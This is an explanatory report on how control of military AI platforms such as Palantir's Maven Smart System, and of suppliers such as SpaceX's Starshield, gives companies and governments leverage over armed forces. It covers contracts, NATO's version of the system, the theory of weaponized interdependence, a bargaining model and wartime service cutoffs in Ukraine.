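# How control of military AI platforms and their suppliers can concentrate state power

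## Military AI platforms and the companies that supply them

A military AI platform is shared software and infrastructure that connects an armed force's data, AI models and people, and through which those people do much of their work. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense and, in a separate version, for NATO. Staff officers use it to watch a battlefield on a map, pick out targets, choose a weapon for each and see what the strike did. Other companies provide communications, computing and AI models for the system, and any company that provides one of these layers is a supplier. Palantir is also the integrator, meaning the supplier whose software connects the data sources to the models and shows the results to users.

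Officials and reporters use "Maven" for both the Maven Smart System and the wider Pentagon program that began in 2017. The program includes target-recognition AI that feeds the Maven Smart System but is not part of that system.

### From a drone to a commander's screen

Video from a surveillance drone is one of many feeds into the Maven Smart System. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024 and uses considerably more now, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer for which CSIS, a Washington research institute, saw unpublished Palantir documents. The sources include satellite photographs, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Some of the sensors belong to companies. NATO's satellite surveillance programme, for instance, combines what member states contribute with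 what commercial providers sell, according to *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches initial operational capability*, from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's IT.

The video then has to travel by radio, cable or satellite to a place with computers. CSIS does not name a carrier for this step. Starshield is one commercial service of this kind, and Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes it as a military service that uses the Starlink satellite constellation. The US Army is also buying TITAN, a crewed ground station that turns data from space, aerial and ground sensors into targeting information. TITAN is a separate product from Maven, but Palantir is the lead contractor for both. Anduril, L3Harris and Sierra Nevada are among the firms that supply subsystems for TITAN.

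It is less clear who owns the computers. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says Maven runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. This is weak evidence, and for NATO's version it is hard to reconcile with AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. In that article, Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, says the system runs on NATO's own servers in NATO's own data centre. In the United States, secure computing is scarce. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a senior official said in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and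 contractors would operate.

At this stage, AI analyses the vehicles for the first time. Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled images to recognise particular kinds of object, search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that commanders have put off limits. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label. Some of these models come from sources other than Palantir. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping for the US government, took charge of producing them, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences.

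Palantir's contribution is to combine the detections with other intelligence. Drone video, ground radar and signals intelligence arrive in different formats, and analysts used to consult them on separate terminals, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The Maven Smart System puts all of this data on a single map. It also enforces rules about who may see what. If a country gives NATO an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can attach that condition to the file, and the image will not appear in the targeting part of the system. The American version has a comparable function for foreign disclosure, which tracks the policy, processes requests and sends cleared intelligence to partner countries automatically.

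A large language model on top of this system lets an analyst ask in ordinary English what has changed near the vehicles since yesterday, or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir connects to such models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. On the Pentagon's classified networks, it used Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to order the model's removal in 2026. An unnamed NGA official cited by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS gives no measurements behind either number, so both are best read as an insider's estimates.

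Palantir also makes the user interface that the commander sees. When she selects the boxed vehicle, the system lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. She can then order the strike and watch the result through the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this sequence used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people copying detections from one to the next.

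The last layer is the supplier's staff. In March 2026 the Army paid Palantir $188,093 to keep support staff at Fort Knox, Kentucky, for about seven months to help its Fifth Corps with Maven. Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox* describes the work as onsite technical help and maintenance. The order is tiny by defence standards, but it places company employees inside the headquarters that depends on the software.

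### From Google's withdrawal to the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 with the narrower aim of using software to find and label objects in drone video, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the military work, and Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards. The program has therefore already survived the loss of a major supplier, though at the time it was a video-labelling project and no command was yet ordering strikes through it.

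Palantir's position strengthened over the following years. In May 2023 the Defense Department published a redacted notice justifying the purchase of the company's software without competition, which made the name "Maven Smart System" public (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). A five-year contract followed in May 2024, which Palantir executives expected to cover five combatant commands at first (the headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as Europe, or for a function, such as transport). In August 2025 the Marine Corps finalised a licence for every Marine, from front-line units to training bases (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*). By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system.

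On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo directing the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own entry in the Pentagon's budget. A program of record stays in the department's multi-year spending plan unless someone decides to remove it, whereas an experiment needs new funding each year and can end when its sponsor leaves. Feinberg wrote that the status would bring "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NGA's imagery part of Maven had held this status since 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*, and the memo extended the approach to the whole department. Feinberg also moved oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office within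 30 days and put the Army in charge of the contracts.

His deadline was 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. Harper reported the order on 22 September but did not report that the department had carried it out.

Feinberg's reason was a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American services and, eventually, those of allies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the plan and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals. Maven is the part that exists and that people use, which probably explains why so much of the plan now depends on it.

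CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what they could have managed before they had the system. Stanley put the total after 38 days at 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 give some idea of where the speed comes from. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

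These figures measure output, and a count of targets struck does not show how many were the right ones. CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it offers no error rates to support that. The figures do show dependence on the software, since a staff of 20 cannot do the work of 2,000 by hand if it stops working.

### How many users, and how many dollars

The user count comes from officials' remarks, and no public document defines what a user is. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, reported more than 20,000 active users across more than 35 software tools (DefenseScoop, *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*, 2025). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September 2026. Whitworth may have been counting users of the wider Maven program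 and Mazol only those of Palantir's system. Still, the May and January figures are consistent with Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, since 20,000 users growing at that rate from May 2025 would have reached 50,000 in January.

Press reports value Maven at either $1.3 billion or $13 billion, and neither figure is the amount spent. The smaller one is a contract ceiling, the most the government may order before it has to change the contract's terms. The original ceiling, set in May 2024, was $480 million. A year later the Pentagon added $795 million, raising the ceiling to $1.275 billion, available until May 2029. An Army official told DefenseScoop at the time that the increase anticipated future demand and had not led to any decision to buy.

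The larger figure comes from the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which says investment in the platform has grown to $13 billion. The article itself mentions no such contract. The number most likely originates in a Pentagon-wide budget line that the article cites, $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026. Of that, $9.4 billion is for unmanned aircraft and only $1.2 billion is for supporting software.

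The article also mentions a $10 billion agreement between Palantir and the Army, and other accounts fold this into Maven's price. It covers every commercial product Palantir sells, for the Army and any other part of the Defense Department, for up to ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) described the sum as a maximum that commits it to nothing. What the government has legally committed to pay is the obligated amount, and federal contract records, which HigherGov and Voidly republish, show how far below the ceilings it was when they were last updated:

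| Contract | What it buys | Ceiling | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Maven contract, 2024 | Maven software and licences | $1.275 billion to 2029 | $292.7 million by September 2025 (Voidly) |
| Second Maven contract, 2024 | Access for all the armed services | $99.8 million over five years (Palantir) | $70.7 million by September 2025 (Voidly) |
| Army enterprise agreement, 2025 | Any Palantir commercial product | $10 billion over up to ten years | $13.8 million by August 2025 (HigherGov) |

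HigherGov lists both $292.7 million and $328.9 million for the main contract. The difference equals the $36.2 million backlog listed on the same page, so the higher figure is most likely the value of orders placed. The $70.7 million figure comes from a record for Maven production licences that matches Palantir's description of the second contract, but the record does not list the $99.8 million ceiling.

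The totals have grown since. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) reports later awards to Palantir of $127 million for TITAN and $48.1 million for software to manage ammunition. Some Maven spending has also moved to the enterprise agreement, including the Fort Knox support staff and a January 2026 order that HigherGov lists at up to $3.2 million, so the main Maven contract no longer covers all of Maven's cost. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has asked Congress for a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. That one-year request exceeds the ceiling of the main Maven contract.

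Palantir was the only bidder for both the main contract and the enterprise agreement. The government's stated reason for the single bid on the enterprise agreement was that only one company could provide the product.

### NATO's version

NATO completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that it took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, and calls the procurement one of the fastest in the alliance's history. RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) reproduces a Financial Times passage in which an analyst calls the pace "insane by defence standards", since military software usually takes years to buy and certify and is out of date when it arrives. NATO saved time by not holding a competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*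 also cites a NATO representative as saying that nine member nations were already using Maven, which must have made a rival product harder to sell. NATO's announcement gave no price.

On 22 June 2026 the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning that NCIA found it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. A separate security board cleared it for NATO's classified network, so staff may use it in real missions as well as exercises. It may not have reached every headquarters yet. The command at Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start installing it only that spring, and Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes the rollout to subordinate headquarters as work still to be done. David counts more than 10,000 users.

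NATO has tried to avoid relying on one company. Its version of Maven accepts outside AI models, and NATO names two suppliers so far, Mistral AI of France and Meta of the United States. Firms from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have also connected their products. Palantir's engineers provide the software and the system models, and military staff build applications on top. They had built nearly 50 by the time of David's speech, reported in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. David says that NATO owns its data and controls every software update. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, also says that neither the company nor the US government could switch the system off remotely. Exame, which reported his claim in October 2026, notes that no independent technical finding supports it. Some European governments and parliaments are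 unconvinced and want their own alternatives.

These arrangements give a few people and companies considerable control. NATO can swap Mistral's model for Meta's, but both reach the user through Palantir's software. Two US Army officers lead the NATO team of eight that runs the project for the alliance's 32 member states, which now share intelligence they would once have guarded in separate systems. The Pentagon is Palantir's customer and part of the government whose laws bind the company, but its commanders now plan strikes using a product it cannot get from another supplier.

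## What it means to control a platform others depend on

NATO owns the servers that its version of Maven runs on, while Palantir writes the software and is bound by American law. Whether NATO, Palantir or Washington controls the system depends on whether "control" means legal authority, ownership or practical control. Legal authority is the right to give orders about a system and punish people who ignore them. Ownership is the right to sell the system, charge for it or appoint someone to run it. Practical control is the ability to change the system's behavior at short notice, and it usually belongs to whoever has the passwords, the source code and the engineers.

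Ownership, legal authority and operation lie with different parties in the case of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send one another payment instructions. The member banks own SWIFT as a cooperative. Its headquarters are near Brussels, which puts it under European law. Its own staff run the network, and only they can actually disconnect a bank. In March 2012 the European Union prohibited messaging services for a list of Iranian banks, and SWIFT's staff disconnected them. The member banks had to accept this even though they owned the network. Farrell and Newman (2019), who recount the episode, quote a former chief executive of SWIFT calling it "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

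A government that uses its legal authority over a supplier can also cut off users it did not mean to target. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its authority over exports to order the AI developer Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

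A state can own a data centre and still need a supplier's software, updates and security practices to run it, as Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?*. To leave a cloud provider, a ministry may have to rewrite its applications, move very large datasets, replace its login systems, rebuild any models it has tuned, and retrain its staff. Even with full legal jurisdiction over the service, the ministry may be unable to move without interrupting it.

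### Five levers

Whoever controls a platform in practice can use it against a user in several ways. The most direct is to deny access by closing accounts or stopping the service. The controller can also restrict access gradually, through delays and price rises, or only in certain places. For example, the operator of a satellite service such as Starshield can cut off one region and leave the rest running. The user notices straight away, and the press usually does too.

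A holder can instead restrict use, so that the customer keeps access but can't use the product for some tasks. The limit may be a contract clause, which people have to enforce, or it may be trained into the model, which then declines requests without anyone at the company having to decide case by case.

Changing the software is much harder to spot than cutting off access. Suppose an update made Maven's vision model slightly less likely to draw a box around a half-hidden vehicle. Commanders would see fewer targets on the map, and it might take them weeks to work out why. This could happen even if the engineers meant no harm, because an update that improves results on average can worsen them for one army in one kind of terrain.

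Whoever runs the servers may also be able to observe the data, and the user may never find out. The contents are obviously valuable, but patterns of use are informative too, even to an operator who cannot read the queries. For example, a sudden rise in searches along one stretch of border suggests that a staff is planning something there.

The last way a company can gain leverage is by supplying the operators. If Palantir recalled the support staff it sent to Fort Knox, the software would keep running, but the Army's Fifth Corps would gradually discover how much it had relied on them. Company staff also learn how a headquarters works, which makes them valuable to the headquarters and gives the company knowledge that the customer's auditors may not have.

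Governments and companies have different means of control. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes governments restricting exports of chips, design tools and cloud services, while companies ration scarce capacity, set licence terms, change interfaces and turn customers away. A government would struggle to rewrite a ranking algorithm itself, but it may be able to order the company to do it, which effectively gives the government the company's means of control as well.

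A supplier's control depends heavily on where the software runs. A supplier that hosts the service can use all of these levers from its own offices. If the customer runs a copy on its own servers, as Colonel David says NATO does, the supplier will find it much harder to shut down or monitor the software remotely, but it can still stop sending updates and people. Without updates, the copy would keep working for a while, but its vision models would gradually become less accurate as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage, and new security holes would stay open.

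### What a state has to keep for itself

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) examines the problem from the user's side. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over six elements of an AI-supported decision, and it describes five pathways through which a supplier can shape military decisions without holding command. The paper lists the elements and the pathways separately, so the pairing in this table is approximate.

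| Element | What the state keeps control of | Supplier pathway that most directly threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which operations | Normative drift: staff come to expect whatever the main product does conveniently |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task, and what takes over if one fails | Withdrawal leverage: the supplier suspends, narrows, reprices or delays access |
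| Version | When to upgrade, return to an older version or change models | Version drift: the supplier alters the model, its safety filters or its terms of access |
| Constraint | What the system refuses, and when it sends a case to a more senior person | Policy injection: the supplier writes its own limits into the model or the contract |
| Audit | Logs and records that let someone reconstruct a decision | Audit asymmetry: only the supplier can tell why the model withheld or changed an answer |
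| Action | Final approval, above all where force is involved | None directly |

The bottom row matters most for the usual reassurance that a human approves every strike involving military AI. All five pathways leave that approval in place, but a commander can sign off every target and still be choosing from a list that someone else's software drew up, under limits that someone else set. Wei and Shu conclude that an armed force can keep a human in the loop and still have little decision sovereignty. They also think a force can rely heavily on foreign models and keep its decision sovereignty, as long as its own software controls when to call on them and what to do with the answers.

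If David is right about who controls the updates, NATO has version sovereignty over its Maven system. It has only partial routing sovereignty, because Palantir's software does the routing between models.

The framework is useful as a checklist, but it is not evidence of anything suppliers have done. Wei and Shu say their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They leave tests to future work, such as measuring how well a system works when one of its models becomes unavailable. They also promote a design, the "Energetic Paradigm", built around models that the state can replace, and they keep its inner workings secret. None of this makes the six elements wrong, but nobody has yet shown that an armed force that scores well on them is harder to coerce.

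### Weaponized interdependence

In a 2019 paper, Farrell and Newman explain why some states can use these levers against much of the world while most states cannot use them at all. They call it weaponized interdependence when a state uses its control of a network's centre to spy on or coerce others who cannot easily leave the network.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computer exchanges, and the ties between them. In most large networks that people build, a few nodes have very many ties and the rest have few. Part of the reason is economic, since connecting through a central node requires fewer links. Linking the systems of 32 countries directly to one another takes 496 connections, while linking each of them to one centre takes 32.

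As a network grows, its centre gets bigger, because newcomers choose services that most of their partners already use, which are more valuable to them. Even a slight preference for well-connected nodes produces large inequalities in connections over time. The operators of central nodes also see more and learn faster, which gives others another reason to connect to them. Once this pattern is established, even a rival with a better product has to persuade many users to switch at the same time. Farrell and Newman expect the pattern to hold over the short to medium term, but not forever.

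In the 1970s a New York bank, now Citibank, built a messaging system and hoped that other banks would adopt it. Its competitors in Europe and America worried about depending on a rival, so they created SWIFT together. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT was a monopoly and had to accept more kinds of member, and as a result still more institutions came to depend on it. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it. The founders had avoided relying on one bank's hub, but the hub they built became much larger, and governments later used it for purposes the founders had not planned.

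Farrell and Newman describe two such uses. The first, the panopticon effect, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else. In 1992, an international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT complied. It could not easily refuse, because it kept a copy of them at a data centre in Virginia.

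The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to a network. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, cutting off Iran's central bank and other major institutions from the international payment system. Ending the ban became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the eventual deal included lifting it.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a network's hubs to watch others or cut them off only if it has effective jurisdiction over those hubs and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to exploit them. The second condition matters a great deal in their cases. The EU had SWIFT on its territory but no agency comparable to the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it acted against Iran only when its members agreed, under pressure from Washington. The United States had most of the internet's large companies, and its laws let intelligence agencies collect foreigners'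 data from them, so it could watch. But it had also committed itself to keeping online commerce largely free of government control, so it had few legal tools for making those companies cut others off, and for the most part it did not try.

A company can evidently yield to a foreign government over the objections of the one whose law governs it. By 2018, the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened sanctions if SWIFT kept serving Iran. The EU, whose law applies to SWIFT, objected. SWIFT still removed important Iranian institutions, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

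Farrell and Newman call their two cases a plausibility probe of the theory. This modest claim is the right one, because both cases come from areas in which the United States is unusually strong. They also expect the theory to fail in the oil market, which has so many sellers and routes that nobody holds a single point of control. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that writers now attach the word "weaponized" to almost everything.

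That warning applies to military AI. The Pentagon's reliance on Palantir is mostly an ordinary case of one buyer depending on one seller, which can be explained without a theory of networks. NATO's Maven is closer to the kind of network Farrell and Newman describe. It becomes more valuable to each member as other members add intelligence, and a country that left would lose the shared intelligence picture as well as the software. Cost does more than network effects to concentrate the supply of AI models. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a company with its own cloud can reserve scarce processors, spread its costs over many services and build its model into software that people already use. Freely downloadable models reduce this advantage somewhat, but the people running them still depend on a supplier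 for chips.

### When a company holds the centre

Farrell and Newman's theory is about states. They treat companies mainly as entities under state jurisdiction, and largely assume that a company will do what a capable government tells it. Google's exit from Project Maven is a counterexample, since the US government had full jurisdiction over Google and still lost it as a supplier.

Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, makes the general case using the internet cables under the Atlantic. One cable, TAT-14, ran for 19 years until December 2020 and belonged to a consortium of 48 telecommunications companies, many of them wholly or partly state-owned. Global technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon have since become the main investors in new cables. Although the old and new networks look about equally centralised on a diagram, Gjesvik finds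 that states have much less control over the new one and now need the companies' support to exploit it.

He lists four things that decide whether a state can get its way with a company. The first is relative power, since a large company may invest elsewhere if a government pushes it too hard. The second is alignment, which can make power irrelevant: if the company's managers share the government's aims, perhaps because they used to work in government, nobody has to force them. The third is the physical structure of the network and the way people operate it, which may make some orders impossible to carry out. The fourth is legitimacy, because an order that the company and the public regard as improper is harder to enforce. His evidence concerns cables, and a defence contractor that depends on government contracts is surely easier to pressure than Google.

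When a company owns the platform, both the company and its home government may control users' access. The company can restrict or withdraw the service under its terms of service, without any parliament's approval, for reasons that include profit, fear of lawsuits and moral objections from its staff. Its home government can also order it to act, and the company may comply, refuse or be caught between two governments, as SWIFT was in 2018. A foreign ministry assessing how secure its access is therefore has to predict what both the company and its government will do.

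Drezner's definition of weaponized interdependence can include companies, since he writes of an "actor" exploiting its position where Farrell and Newman write of states. He adds that company-run hubs can grow so large partly because governments worry less about joining a private firm's network than a foreign state's. Europeans, for example, are wary of Russian gas pipelines. By the time anyone thinks of using a company's hub for coercion, leaving it has become expensive.

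### Power as the other side's dependence

Older theories of power do not depend on networks. The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945, after studying how Nazi Germany had traded with the small countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany bought so much of what they produced that they could not easily find other customers. The trade benefited both sides, but it still gave Germany influence because Germany could stop buying, which would have hurt the small countries far more than Germany.

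In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a general rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. B can counter A's power by wanting it less, finding another source, joining with others who need it, or becoming more necessary to A.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye added time to the analysis of dependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a cut-off if it suffers before it can react, and vulnerable if it keeps suffering after doing all it can to adapt. Two armies might suffer equally on the first day without Maven, but the one that can have a substitute running in a month is far less vulnerable than the one that needs two years, and it has far less reason to give way.

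Farrell and Newman think that accounts of this kind miss something because they look at countries two at a time. Dependence on a network differs from dependence on a single partner mostly in how hard it is to leave. Drezner observes that a country usually finds it harder to escape a network, because everyone it deals with is on the network too. The older accounts still explain how much leverage a threat gives whoever makes it.

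### What a threat to withdraw is worth

Suppose an armed force uses a targeting platform, and the supplier threatens to withdraw it unless the force accepts some demand, say a higher price. All figures here are invented. Without the service the force loses *L* a month. It needs *T* months to get a replacement working and pays *S* to switch. If the supplier carries out the threat, the force loses *LT* + *S* altogether. The supplier may be bluffing, so the force multiplies this by *p*, the chance that the supplier goes through with it. That gives the average cost of saying no, and a force that thinks only about money would concede at most

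*p*(*LT* + *S*).

Let *L* be $10 million a month, *T* 18 months, *S* $40 million and *p* 0.25. Waiting costs $180 million and switching costs $40 million, so the full loss is $220 million. The most the force would concede is a quarter of that, or $55 million. If the force keeps a second supplier on standby, and this cuts the wait to two months and the switching cost to $10 million, the full loss falls to $30 million and the most the force would concede falls to $7.5 million. The table shows the effects of the shorter wait and the lower switching cost separately, with *L* and *p* unchanged.

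| Situation | *T* (months) | *S* ($ million) | Loss if the supplier withdraws ($ million) | Most the user would concede ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative ready | 18 | 40 | 220 | 55 |
| Switching is cheaper but no faster | 18 | 10 | 190 | 47.5 |
| Switching is faster but no cheaper | 2 | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| Standby supplier | 2 | 10 | 30 | 7.5 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from speed. In this example, a contract clause that makes the old supplier pay most of the moving costs would lower the ceiling only to $47.5 million, because the force would still spend 18 months without the service.

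The same numbers may explain why armed forces so often have no standby. A standby saves $47.5 million in bargaining power each time someone makes such a threat. If it costs $5 million a year to maintain and a threat occurs once in ten years, the force spends $50 million to save $47.5 million, and a budget office would reasonably cancel it. This calculation omits the standby's value in bankruptcies, technical failures and its other uses, which a budget can easily omit too.

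The weak point of the formula is *p*, the probability that the supplier carries out its threat, because it varies with what the supplier would lose by withdrawing. Once the user has refused, withdrawing brings the supplier no direct benefit. The supplier loses the revenue and the customer, probably for good, and may face a lawsuit or a furious government. A supplier that cares only about this one deal would back down, and a user that knows this can treat *p* as close to zero. The threat becomes believable when the supplier has another reason to act. It may want to show its other customers that it carries out its threats, it may object to the use on principle, or its home government may have ordered it to stop. In the last case, *p* is close to one and no concession to the supplier will help.

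Withdrawing access also hurts the holder's reputation, because every other customer sees it and starts to think about alternatives. Drezner warns that states that overuse a hub risk its central position. He cites China, which withheld rare-earth exports from Japan during a dispute in 2010 and ended up with less power to coerce. Farrell and Newman report that European politicians began discussing their own payment channel after the American threats of 2018, though they doubted that the EU could build one strong enough. Few holders are self-sufficient. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* points out that American chip designers and cloud companies rely on Asian factories and memory makers. A state that controls one layer can therefore be exposed on another, and Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* describes the United States learning this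 from rivals with their own chokepoints.

The calculation also assumes that the supplier will not demand more after winning a concession. A supplier that has won $55 million once knows what the threat is worth and can repeat it next year, so a sensible user would concede less than the ceiling or insist on some guarantee. The formula also covers only the threat to withdraw. A holder can secretly monitor the data without threatening anyone, which gives the user no chance to refuse.

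The most serious problem is that *L* is an amount of money. A headquarters that loses its map in the middle of an offensive may lose soldiers, or strike a building that the system would have marked as off limits. A peacetime figure of ten million dollars a month is a poor measure of the harm from one such night. A commander in this position might agree to almost anything, including terms that can't be expressed in money, such as letting the supplier decide which operations it will support. Lives can matter to the supplier too, since employees who believe that their product is helping to kill people wrongly may want to withdraw it no matter what the customer offers.

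## Cutting off or limiting a service in wartime

The best evidence of what happens when someone limits a service during a war comes from satellite internet in Ukraine. Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink and its military version, Starshield. These are communications networks, not AI systems, but drones and military software depend on them. Pilots use them to steer drones, and headquarters use them to share images and positions. An army that loses the connection can no longer use much of this technology, however good the software is.

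Starlink connects a portable dish to more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit. Some Starshield services add dedicated terminals and extra security, but their data travels over the same satellites (The Indian Express, *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability*, 2026). Ukraine gets Starshield under American government contracts. So when a Ukrainian terminal stops working, the cause could be the company that runs the satellites or the government that holds the contract.

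### Kherson, 2022

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were retaking land around the southern city of Kherson when their Starlink terminals stopped working. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine took the town later in the same counteroffensive.

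SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not say which part was wrong. A few months earlier, Musk had written of such a shutdown, "We would never do such a thing." Both statements conflict with the accounts of three unnamed people who knew of the order and four people who described the outage from the Ukrainian side. These accounts are consistent with each other, which makes them more persuasive than a general denial. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or why Musk ordered it, though the three people who knew of the order thought he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons.

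People often confuse the cutoff near Kherson with a story about Crimea from the same month. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage in Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service can frustrate a plan, but the troops near Kherson lost a service they were already using in combat.

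SpaceX was not receiving American government money for Starlink in Ukraine when Kyiv made the Crimea request, according to Dennis (2023). The Pentagon began paying later. Senator Jeanne Shaheen had asked officials in classified briefings who controlled the use of Starlink in Ukraine, and said she had not received answers. The question of control was harder three years later because the government had become the customer.

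### The speed limit of October 2026

Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving drones and vehicles in Ukraine began to lose their connection. By 15 October they worked in motion again, but only up to about 160 km/h (100 mph). According to The Insider (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, wrote that the armed forces had received no warning and that the change had disrupted several missions. One army corps on the southeastern front saw links drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning*. The drones kept flying during these gaps but were harder to control.

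A speed limit restricts a service selectively. It makes a strike drone much less useful but doesn't affect a stationary dish at a command post. SpaceX had already used one against Russia. In February 2026, after Russian forces fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones, the company made terminals in Ukraine reboot if they exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes, and it kept a list of approved terminals, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). Russia lost its access, but the low limit on the commercial service also applied to Ukraine, which left its fast drones more dependent on Starshield.

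President Trump said on 22 October that the problem was over, but Ukrainian officials still reported limits the next day. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed that both systems were working again at speeds above 400 km/h.

This lasted just over two weeks. Drone units say the limit returned on 10 November. On 13 November, a defence ministry source said specialists had recorded a cut-off at 161 km/h over all Russian-occupied Ukrainian territory, but none over territory that Kyiv controls. SpaceX told the news site Axios, "This is false. There has been no change," according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*. The company told Ukraine that any trouble was a technical issue.

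A technical fault seems unlikely given where the problems occurred. In October Ukraine tried its terminals in EU countries, where they worked at full speed, according to LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026). A setting tied to location would explain why the problems stopped at Ukraine's border in October and at the front line in November. Still, some of the trouble may be accidental. Pilots interviewed in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report, say that they sometimes reach 125 mph over occupied land and at other times lose the link while flying slowly.

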